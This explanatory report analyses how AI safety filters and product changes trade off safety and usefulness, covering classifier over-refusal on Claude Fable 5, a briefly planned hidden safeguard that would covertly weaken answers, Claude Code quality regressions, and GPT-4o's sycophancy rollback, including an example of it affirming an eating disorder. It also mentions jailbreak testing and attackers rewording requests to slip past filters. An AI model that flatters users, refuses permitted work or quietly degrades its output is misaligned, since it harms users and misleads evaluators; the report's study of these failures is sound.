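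Outside tests suggest that refusals in one field can be common even when the average refusal rate is very low. In the protein-design tests by Weidener and colleagues, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher for models reached through Anthropic's systems than for the rest. Of those refusals, 99.8% carried the same reason code. Rewording the general instructions changed the refusal rates of Anthropic's models by at most 7 percentage points, compared with 27 to 87 points for three other companies' models. Weidener and colleagues conclude that the refusals probably come from the systems around the model, as they would with a filter, and not from the model itself. If so, a developer who tested only the model would miss them. The tests used newer models than the one in the 0.05% measurement, so they do not contradict that figure.

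*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) is a test set of 542 biology prompts written by experts. Of these, 249 concern the most dangerous knowledge and 144 are harmless, including some deliberately close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous. The other 149 cover research that could be misused, which Marshall and colleagues think a model should refuse to discuss with the general public but not with verified scientists. Whether refusing one of these 149 prompts is a false positive depends on who is asking, which a filter usually can't determine reliably from the conversation alone.

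## Tightening and loosening the filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic faced this problem on a large scale with Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of vetted organisations could use. To offer the model to everyone, Anthropic added classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Over the next five months, Anthropic tightened these filters once and loosened them three times. Each time, it gave a figure for the gain in either safety or usefulness and described the effect on the other only in words.

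### A wide margin at launch

When a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice about the switch. This is called a fallback. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 had to set up a fallback themselves, or their flagged requests failed, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests.

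Whether flagged tasks fall back to Opus 4.8 matters a great deal for task completion. Suppose Fable 5 completes 80% of some kind of task and Opus 4.8 completes 70%. If the filter flags 10 of 100 such tasks, the user can expect to lose one completed task with the fallback and eight without it.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The middle two are "dual use", meaning both attackers and defenders have reasons to make them.

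| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false positives |

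The safety margin consists of the harmless and low-risk requests that the filter also blocks. As Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin helps the filter catch more harmful requests. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that barely gets a request past the filter still reaches only tasks that were unlikely to do harm. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and in biology it covered almost the whole subject.

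The filters did well in safety tests before the launch. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Users soon found examples. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* recounts that a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to the older model. DCOD's *Claude Fable 5 d'Anthropic exaspère les experts de la cyber* (2026), a post on a security professional's blog, describes blocks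 on writing an ordinary encryption function, reviewing test code and sharing a link to a technical news article. Most of these requests would be benign under Anthropic's own categories.

### Sessions, requests and professions

The 5% figure is a share of sessions, and it could describe very different filters. If a filter flags each request independently with probability q, the chance of at least one flag in a session of k requests is

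1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If the filter flags 5% of sessions, it flags about 2.5% of requests when each session has two requests, but only 0.26% when each has 20. Long sessions also give the filter more text to check. According to Anthropic's help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. An agent that opens hundreds of files can therefore set off the filter with text the user never typed.

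A rate per request can also understate the loss. After a switch, the app stays on the older model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. If the filter flags only the third request in a conversation of 20, the rate is 5%, but the older model answers 18 of the 20 requests. Switching back may not help, because the flagged request is still in the conversation and can trigger the filter again.

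Either rate can also hide the effect on one profession, as the average for the 2025 filter did with expert chemistry. If biology and security sessions make up 4% of the total, and the filter interrupts 90% of them and 1.4% of the rest, the overall session rate is still just under 5%. Yet a biologist would rarely finish a working session on Fable 5. Biologists need to know the rate for biology sessions or, better, how many of their usual tasks the system still completes.

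### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users could not see. It targeted requests for help in building the most advanced language models, such as work on the computing systems used to train them. In the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, instead of falling back to another model.

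*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of the passage, in which Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activations or slightly adjusting its parameters. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic imposed the restriction because Fable 5 could speed up other AI developers who might not have comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a filter would also work against developers who ignored them.

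Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that they expected a tool either to do what they asked or to refuse openly. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict this work but made a serious mistake in how it did so. Anthropic apologised the day after the launch, and the June 11 system card describes a visible fallback to an Opus model instead.

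Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Secrecy probably did allow a narrower filter. When blocks are visible, people trying to evade the filter can reword a request until the notice stops appearing, so the filter has to cover a wider range of requests to catch the reworded versions. But a hidden false positive is worse for the user, who may build on a deliberately weakened answer for days, when a notice would have let them try another model immediately.

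Hidden degradation also makes outside tests misleading. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 50 AI research tasks, 30 of which it would complete without restrictions. A hidden safeguard affects 20 of the tasks and cuts the success rate on those from 60% to 30%. The model then completes 24 tasks, so the evaluator reports a success rate of 48% instead of 60%. If the developer later removes the safeguard, the evaluator will record a 12-point improvement even though the model itself has not changed. Repeating the test or pairing the results task by task would not reveal the error.

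The 0.03% estimate is not very reassuring here, because a test of AI research ability may consist largely of the requests that the safeguard targets. Such a test is also one way to check whether a model could dangerously accelerate AI development, so a weakened model could look safer than it is. An evaluator can account for the switch once it is visible. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that lists the system as Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8.

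### June: a figure for safety

On June 12, a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for all users. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique. When it announced the model's return on June 30, it reported that the classifier succeeded in over 99% of cases. It also said that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often.

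Anthropic could find the missing figure by running the old and new classifiers on the same harmless coding sessions. If the old classifier flagged 2% of 10,000 sessions and the new one flagged 3%, the difference would be about 100 flags, far more than chance would explain. Anthropic could collect these numbers before users noticed any difference by using a shadow deployment, as it had for an earlier filter.

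The safety figure is incomplete too. It covers one technique, and Anthropic did not report how often the old classifier blocked the same attempts or how well the new one handles variations.

According to Anthropic, the technique gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. Blocked requests now go to Opus 4.8, which can do the same work unless its own safeguards intervene. The new classifier would reduce risk more clearly if the technique also worked on difficult flaws that only Fable 5 could find, but Anthropic's announcement gives no evidence of that. The fix presumably helped get Fable 5 back into use, which most users would value more than avoiding some extra false alarms.

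### August: a figure for usefulness

On August 7, Anthropic loosened the biology filter. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across Anthropic's products in the company's tests. The change mainly helped people with everyday health questions, students and medical staff. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to the newer Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

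For safety, Anthropic wrote only that it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Classifiers with very different miss rates could fit that description, as the threshold model of refusals shows. Suppose the launch classifier flagged 90% of harmless biology requests and the new one flags 13.5%, which is 85% fewer. Suppose also that harmful requests scored 3 standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average. If Anthropic had simply raised the threshold, the share of harmful requests missed would have risen from about 1 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100. If the classifier had instead become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, that share could have stayed at about 1 in 100,000. Real scores will not follow the model's curves exactly.

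Anthropic says the classifier got better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones. This is plausible, because examples of allowed subjects also made its 2025 filter more robust. To demonstrate the improvement, Anthropic would need to report how many harmful and dual-use prompts each classifier caught from the same set. If about 1% of verdicts differed between two equally good classifiers, around 800 prompts would give an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than 1 percentage point. Anthropic tested an earlier filter on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, so a test of this size seems feasible. It would also need new red teaming, because attackers could adapt to the revised rules in ways that recorded attacks don't cover.

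The meaning of the 85% figure also changed. In August, it was the reduction in biology-related fallbacks. On September 1, *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, described it as the reduction in flags on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two reductions can differ. If 80 of every 100 biology fallbacks came from elementary questions and 20 from research, cutting only the first group by 85% would leave 12 + 20 = 32 fallbacks. The total would fall by 68%, and researchers would see no improvement.

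### Who paid for the caution

Anthropic's argument for the wide margin is strongest in biology. Its tests indicated that the unrestricted model could significantly help a malicious actor, and it considered the possible harm catastrophic. Legitimate and harmful work can also look alike. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone. App users whose requests triggered the filters still got an answer from Opus 4.8, the company's best generally available model until the launch.

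But the people hindered by the filters were mostly doing legitimate work, and they got little of the benefit in their own fields. Some also paid for requests that Fable 5 never answered. According to the help page, Anthropic charges for requests blocked by the biology, distillation and AI development filters, even if the block comes before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It doesn't charge for such blocks in cybersecurity, where it says false positives are more common.

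Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Settling the disagreement requires knowing how many harmless requests the margin diverts for each dangerous one that a narrower filter would miss. Even 100,000 harmless requests could be acceptable if the dangerous one would bring someone closer to a working biological weapon, but almost certainly not if it asked for a software flaw that several other models can also find. The announcements don't include this number for biology or cybersecurity, but the case for accepting false positives is much stronger for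 the biology filter at launch than for the coding filter added in June.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity filter as well. It told users of Claude Code, its programming agent, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop came from a new policy that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. In the same announcement, Anthropic described the 60% as a reduction in false positives, but the old rules were meant to block some of the requests that now got through. To separate the effect of the new policy from the reduction in false positives, Anthropic could apply the new rules to a sample of requests that the old filter had blocked and count how many became acceptable only because the policy changed.

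To assess safety, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations and reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. "Critical" is the highest of five levels on the draft scale Anthropic had published after Fable 5's return, so the statement does not rule out a high-severity jailbreak. It is also hard to tell whether the filter had become weaker, because at the original launch Anthropic had reported on universal jailbreaks instead.

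Comparing the two released versions of the same model also shows more directly how much the filters reduce task completion. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Mythos 5.1 completed 60.9% of tasks. Fable 5.1, with its safeguards on and Opus models taking over the blocked tasks, completed 55.8%. Mythos 5.1 has safeguards too, but they are more permissive. The gap of 5.1 points may partly be noise, since Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model on a related science test. Still, this kind of comparison measures lost work instead of counting blocks, and Anthropic could repeat it on biology and security tasks.

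Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across three products, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the filters still block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research, but organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through recently expanded verification programmes. Verifying users lets Anthropic serve some professionals without loosening the filters for everyone.

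If nearly all blocks concerned cybersecurity or biology, these percentages imply that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. About 30 cybersecurity blocks and 15 biology blocks would remain out of every 100 earlier blocks, so biology's share would have risen from a quarter to a third.

Two successive 60% reductions would leave cybersecurity blocks at about 16% of their level on Fable 5 before September, assuming Anthropic measured both reductions comparably. The change since the June launch is unknown because the September baseline presumably included the June classifier's extra false positives, and Anthropic never quantified those.

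Fewer blocks may not reduce the loss of useful work by the same proportion. When Fable 5.2 blocks cybersecurity requests, they still go to Opus 4.8, as they did in June, but Fable has improved twice since then. Each remaining block therefore probably loses the user more useful work than a block did at launch.

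## A length limit that lowered Claude Code's coding scores

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become worse at programming, but at first Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problem. On April 23, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in the harness, the software that sends the model its instructions and runs its tools. Anthropic made two of the changes to reduce waiting times and one to make the model write less, and none of them concerned safety.

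| Change | In use, 2026 | Unwanted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Less capable answers |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | A bug made the model keep losing its earlier reasoning |
| Length limits in the instructions | April 16 to April 20 | Lower coding scores |

The models had not changed, and neither had the API, the service that connects them to other companies' software. Anyone who tested the models through the API would have found nothing wrong.

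### One line in the system prompt

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote much more than its predecessor. According to Anthropic, the extra text made the new model better at hard problems but also used more tokens. Among other remedies, Anthropic added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model with every request. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in the final response, unless the task required more detail.

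Anthropic tested the change for several weeks, found no regression in the evaluations it ran, and released it with Opus 4.7 on April 16. While investigating the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic reversed the change on April 20.

The postmortem does not explain how a limit on prose made the code worse. One plausible reason is that an agent uses the text between tool calls to note what it has found and plan its next step. That text was limited to 25 words even for hard tasks, because the exception for tasks that need more detail applied only to the final response.

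The strength of the evidence for the 3% drop is also unclear, because Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give its size or error bars. "3%" could mean 3 percentage points or 3% of the previous score. If the previous score was 50%, the second reading would be a drop of only 1.5 points, which takes about four times as many tasks to detect as a 3-point drop. A broad set of evaluations is also likely to include one that falls by chance. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance less likely, though both presumably did the same tasks. Still, Anthropic didn't need strong proof to remove the line, because removing it by mistake would at worst have added some unnecessary text.

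Anthropic says the line lowered coding scores in combination with other prompt changes, but doesn't identify them. An example with invented scores shows why this matters for testing.

| Prompt | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Old prompt | 70% |
| Old prompt + length limit | 70% |
| Old prompt + other changes | 70% |
| Old prompt + length limit + other changes | 67% |

A developer who added the length limit to the old prompt would see no loss, but removing it from the complete new prompt would reveal the 3-point difference. Ablations should therefore start from the version that users will get. Removing one line at a time can still miss a harmful line, because if either of two lines is enough to cause the damage, removing only one changes nothing. Testing pairs would solve this, but a prompt of 50 lines has 1,225 pairs. Even testing the 50 lines singly at the 5% level would produce two or three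 apparent effects by chance.

### Why the first tests missed it

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the original set of evaluations was too narrow. Anthropic says only that this set showed no regression and that a broader one did. The original set may have lacked the kind of task that Claude Code got worse at, in which case running it more times would not have helped.

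It may instead have included too few such tasks, which would be a problem of statistical power. If about 10% of tasks switch outcome between versions, as in the earlier example of a paired comparison, a test with 200 tasks will miss a real 3-point drop roughly three times in four. Or the weeks of testing may have used a prompt without some of the other changes. Anthropic could tell these explanations apart by rerunning the original evaluations on the final prompt, with many more runs and tasks.

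Poor test coverage is plausible because, according to Anthropic, Claude Code's first evaluations covered narrow areas such as concision and file edits. The length limit would have raised scores on a concision test. Anthropic later added other evaluations, so this doesn't show what the evaluations covered in April.

Outsiders were unlikely to detect the drop from scores. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code, so changes to the harness can affect its results. A change must be about 13.8 points to be statistically significant with 50 tasks, 4.8 with 350 and 2.3 with 1,400. The length limit was in use for about four days, or 200 tasks, so the threshold would have been about 7 points. A 3-point drop would have reached that threshold only about one time in seven.

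### A loss that Anthropic had measured

Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At "high", Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that "medium" gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, so it made "medium" the default on March 4 and told users why.

Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and made the effort selector more visible, but most users stayed on medium. They may have been satisfied with it, or they may never have thought about the setting. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the high default on April 7 and called the switch to medium the wrong trade-off.

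Whether a small loss of quality is worth a shorter wait depends on what a failure costs the user. Suppose that high effort completes 80% of tasks in 10 minutes each and medium completes 76% in 5 minutes. Medium then saves 5 minutes per task but fails on 4 more tasks in every 100. It saves time overall only if a failure costs the user less than

5 minutes / 0.04 = 125 minutes

A user who notices a broken function immediately would gain from medium, but one who discovers the fault a week later in a large system might lose a whole day. More testing of the model could not have settled this, because Anthropic needed to know more about its users.

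### A bug that needed an idle hour

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit stay available. It also caches text the model has already processed, which makes the next request cheaper. If a session is idle for long enough, the cache expires and the system has to process the whole conversation again. To reduce that cost, Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning a single time when a user returned after more than an hour.

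A bug made the harness continue deleting reasoning at every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task was lost. The model kept working but repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

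The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Idle sessions were an unusual case for the tests, but they are common for some users. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) counted 11 open sessions that had been idle for an hour or more, and estimated spending more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

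A single test that simulated an idle hour and then checked whether the reasoning was still there after several turns could have found this bug, because it occurred every time. Running more tasks would not have exposed it if every task began in a new session. Detecting the length limit's effect, by contrast, required many ordinary tasks and a careful comparison of averages.

### Why the complaints looked like ordinary variation

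Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback. There are always some complaints like these. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that users accused OpenAI in 2023 of making GPT-4 "dumber", which OpenAI denied. The 2026 complaints also varied. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes complaints ranging from slow reading of a simple document to superficial work.

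The three changes also affected different people at different times. From March 26 to April 7, a user could have had lower effort, the caching bug, both or neither. None of the three changes was in effect from April 10 until the length limit was introduced on April 16. Someone who had chosen high effort and always started new sessions would have noticed nothing until mid-April.

Averaging hid the problem too, as it did with refusals of chemistry questions. Suppose that 2% of sessions normally lead to a complaint, and that a bug raises this to 6% in the tenth of sessions that have been idle. The overall rate becomes

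0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 6% = 2.4%

which is easy to mistake for a bad week. Comparing idle sessions with new ones would show a threefold difference.

Other problems were also easy to blame on the known change in effort. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that when asked about the complaints in April, Anthropic referred reporters to a March post by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, about how to change the effort setting. Changing that setting would not have fixed the caching bug.

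Before Anthropic's postmortem, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, analysed her records of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from reading code before changing it to editing straight away. Violations of a rule against stopping early or asking for unnecessary permission rose from none in early March to about ten a day, according to TechRadar's *AMD AI head slams Anthropic's coding tool after months of frustration*.

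Laurenzo's records showed that something had changed more clearly than they showed why. She connected the decline to a February update that hid the model's reasoning, but Cherny said the update affected only the display. She also dated the decline to around February, before Anthropic made any of the three changes in its postmortem, so those changes cannot explain all of it. By then, Opus 4.6 had introduced another change, which let the model decide how long to think.

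Anthropic had faced a similar problem in 2025, when three infrastructure bugs overlapped. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the first bug initially affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. A later change in how the company distributed traffic caused more requests to be affected, and many users had trouble while others saw normal performance.

### What the new controls would have caught

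Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue its ablations. These checks would probably have caught the length limit if they included the evaluation that eventually showed the drop. They would not have caught the caching bug, which was not in the prompt. Anthropic also added guidance to its CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude reads when it works on a codebase, saying that model-specific changes should apply only to the model they are meant for. This would have kept the length limit, which was a response to Opus 4.7, from also affecting users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

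More staff will use the public version of Claude Code instead of test versions. This might have exposed the caching bug sooner, but Anthropic had missed it even when testing public versions. The company is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. With that access, Opus 4.7 found the bug in the original change, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is one success on a known bug, and it doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise.

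When a change could make the model less capable, Anthropic plans to run it for a time before full release (a soak period) and to extend it to more users in stages (a gradual rollout). A gradual rollout is most informative if the developer chooses the early users at random. Other changes then affect the early users and everyone else about equally, so a difference between the two groups is probably due to the change being tested.

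In the invented complaint example, detecting a rise from 2% to 2.4% with 80% power would take about 21,000 sessions in each group. If the developer compared only idle sessions, about 370 per group would be enough. A rollout could also have shown how users felt about lower effort before it became everyone's default. It would have been less useful for the length limit, because a loss of a few points is hard to see in real work that nobody scores. The developer also might not have thought the caching change needed a soak period, since it was supposed to affect only speed and cost.

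Most later evidence on these controls comes from Anthropic's staff. In July, Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, asked whether the team could be completely confident that a prompt change improved the product. Cat Wu said the team could not, though it did a lot to avoid regressions. A designated owner must now approve every change to the system prompt, and different models get different prompts. The team is also turning user complaints into tests of behaviour, such as whether Claude stops after two of five parts to ask if it should continue. Wu said these tests did not yet cover everything. Neither she nor her colleague said how many harmful changes the new checks had stopped.

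In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar reports that the team has since removed over 80% of the system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Many of the old rules suited most requests but not all, or conflicted with what users asked for. One rule limited code comments to a single short line, even though complex code sometimes needs a longer explanation. The team replaced it with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

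The result is plausible, and OpenAI also found that shorter system prompts raised scores in a sample of its coding tests. But Anthropic had also found no regression before it released the length limit, and Shihipar gives no test sizes or margin for the new claim. He says some of the old prompt's strong guidance was meant to prevent disasters such as deleted files. Coding scores alone do not measure whether the newer models are still as careful without that guidance.

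## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests and flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The update had passed the company's tests, and users who tried it in advance had liked it. OpenAI had no release test for this behaviour, whereas Anthropic eventually found the harm from Claude Code's length limit by running a broader set of evaluations.

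OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem published on May 2, describes the update's release and rollback. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Free users had that version by April 29, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder (2025).

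### Why flattery is a safety matter

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. Some examples were silly, such as when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes one of the dangerous ones, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

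OpenAI found that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company treated this as a safety matter because such replies could harm people's mental health, make them emotionally dependent on the chatbot or lead them to take risks. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI later admitted it had not fully recognised how many people were asking for deeply personal advice.

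Sycophancy also makes a model less useful, because someone who asks for an opinion of a business plan and gets only praise has not had the plan assessed.

### What each check showed

OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways. The last was an A/B test, in which the developer gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one.

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
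|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff talking with the model | Some felt its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that blocked the launch |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, usage | Users liked it |

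The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered users trying to do harm, and sycophancy harms users who have no bad intentions. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not made that research part of its release process. A test for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

Accounts differ on how clearly the expert testers identified the problem. OpenAI says that none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found this version too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, OpenAI had a specific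 warning before the launch.

### Why users' approval was a poor test

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back daily. But OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test counted the same kind of rating, so the good result mainly showed that the model had learned to earn approval. A larger A/B test would have measured that approval more precisely without showing whether the replies were better for users.

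Users also rate a reply before acting on it. Someone praised for a bad business plan may give the reply a thumbs-up today and lose money on the plan next year. In its first account, OpenAI conceded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

A developer also can't assume that a rise in daily use is good for users. In an earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long trial with 981 people, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use was harmful, because unhappy people may use ChatGPT more.

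Finally, a small A/B test includes few of the people most at risk. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test with 10,000 users would include about seven of them, too few to change the average rating noticeably.

### How changes that pass separately can fail together

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals with different weights. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

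An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the total reward is

reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × approval score

where w is the weight on users' approval. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The developer makes two changes, each of which raises w by 0.15.

| Version | w | Reward for the frank answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
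|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Either change alone | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Both changes | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The frank answer still earns more with either change alone, but with both the flattering answer earns more, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. The effects of the two changes add up here until w passes 0.4, the point at which the flattering answer overtakes the frank one.

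Small losses can add up in the same way. If a developer allows each change to lower a score by up to 3 points, three changes that each lower it by 2 points could all pass and together lower it by 6. The developer therefore has to compare the combined version with the last release and apply the 3-point margin to that difference.

OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, so testing the changes separately was only part of the problem. It had no release test for sycophancy, either for the separate changes or for the combined model, and "beneficial" meant beneficial on the qualities it measured. One of the changes might have caused sycophancy by itself. Ablations could show whether one did, but OpenAI's postmortem reports none and gives only an "early assessment". Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation, that OpenAI gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked.

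User feedback is unlikely to be the only source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested saved versions of three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Before this training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. This suggests that removing the thumbs-up reward would not be enough to make a model frank. The results are still consistent with OpenAI's explanation, because live ratings from a product may have a stronger effect than fixed pairs of answers.

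The rollback supports this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### When a tester's doubt should block a release

The update's metrics were good, but some expert testers had doubts. OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered the decision to launch the biggest mistake in the episode. But the decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, and the postmortem does not show how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

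The right choice depends on the costs of the two possible errors. If p is the chance that an update has a serious hidden problem, and a pause would reveal it, then pausing is worthwhile when

p × harm from releasing a bad update > (1 − p) × cost of delaying a good one

Suppose that the harm is ten times the cost of the delay. Pausing is then worthwhile if p is above about 9%. Suppose also that 5% of updates have such a problem, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones. When they feel uneasy, p is

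(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 14%

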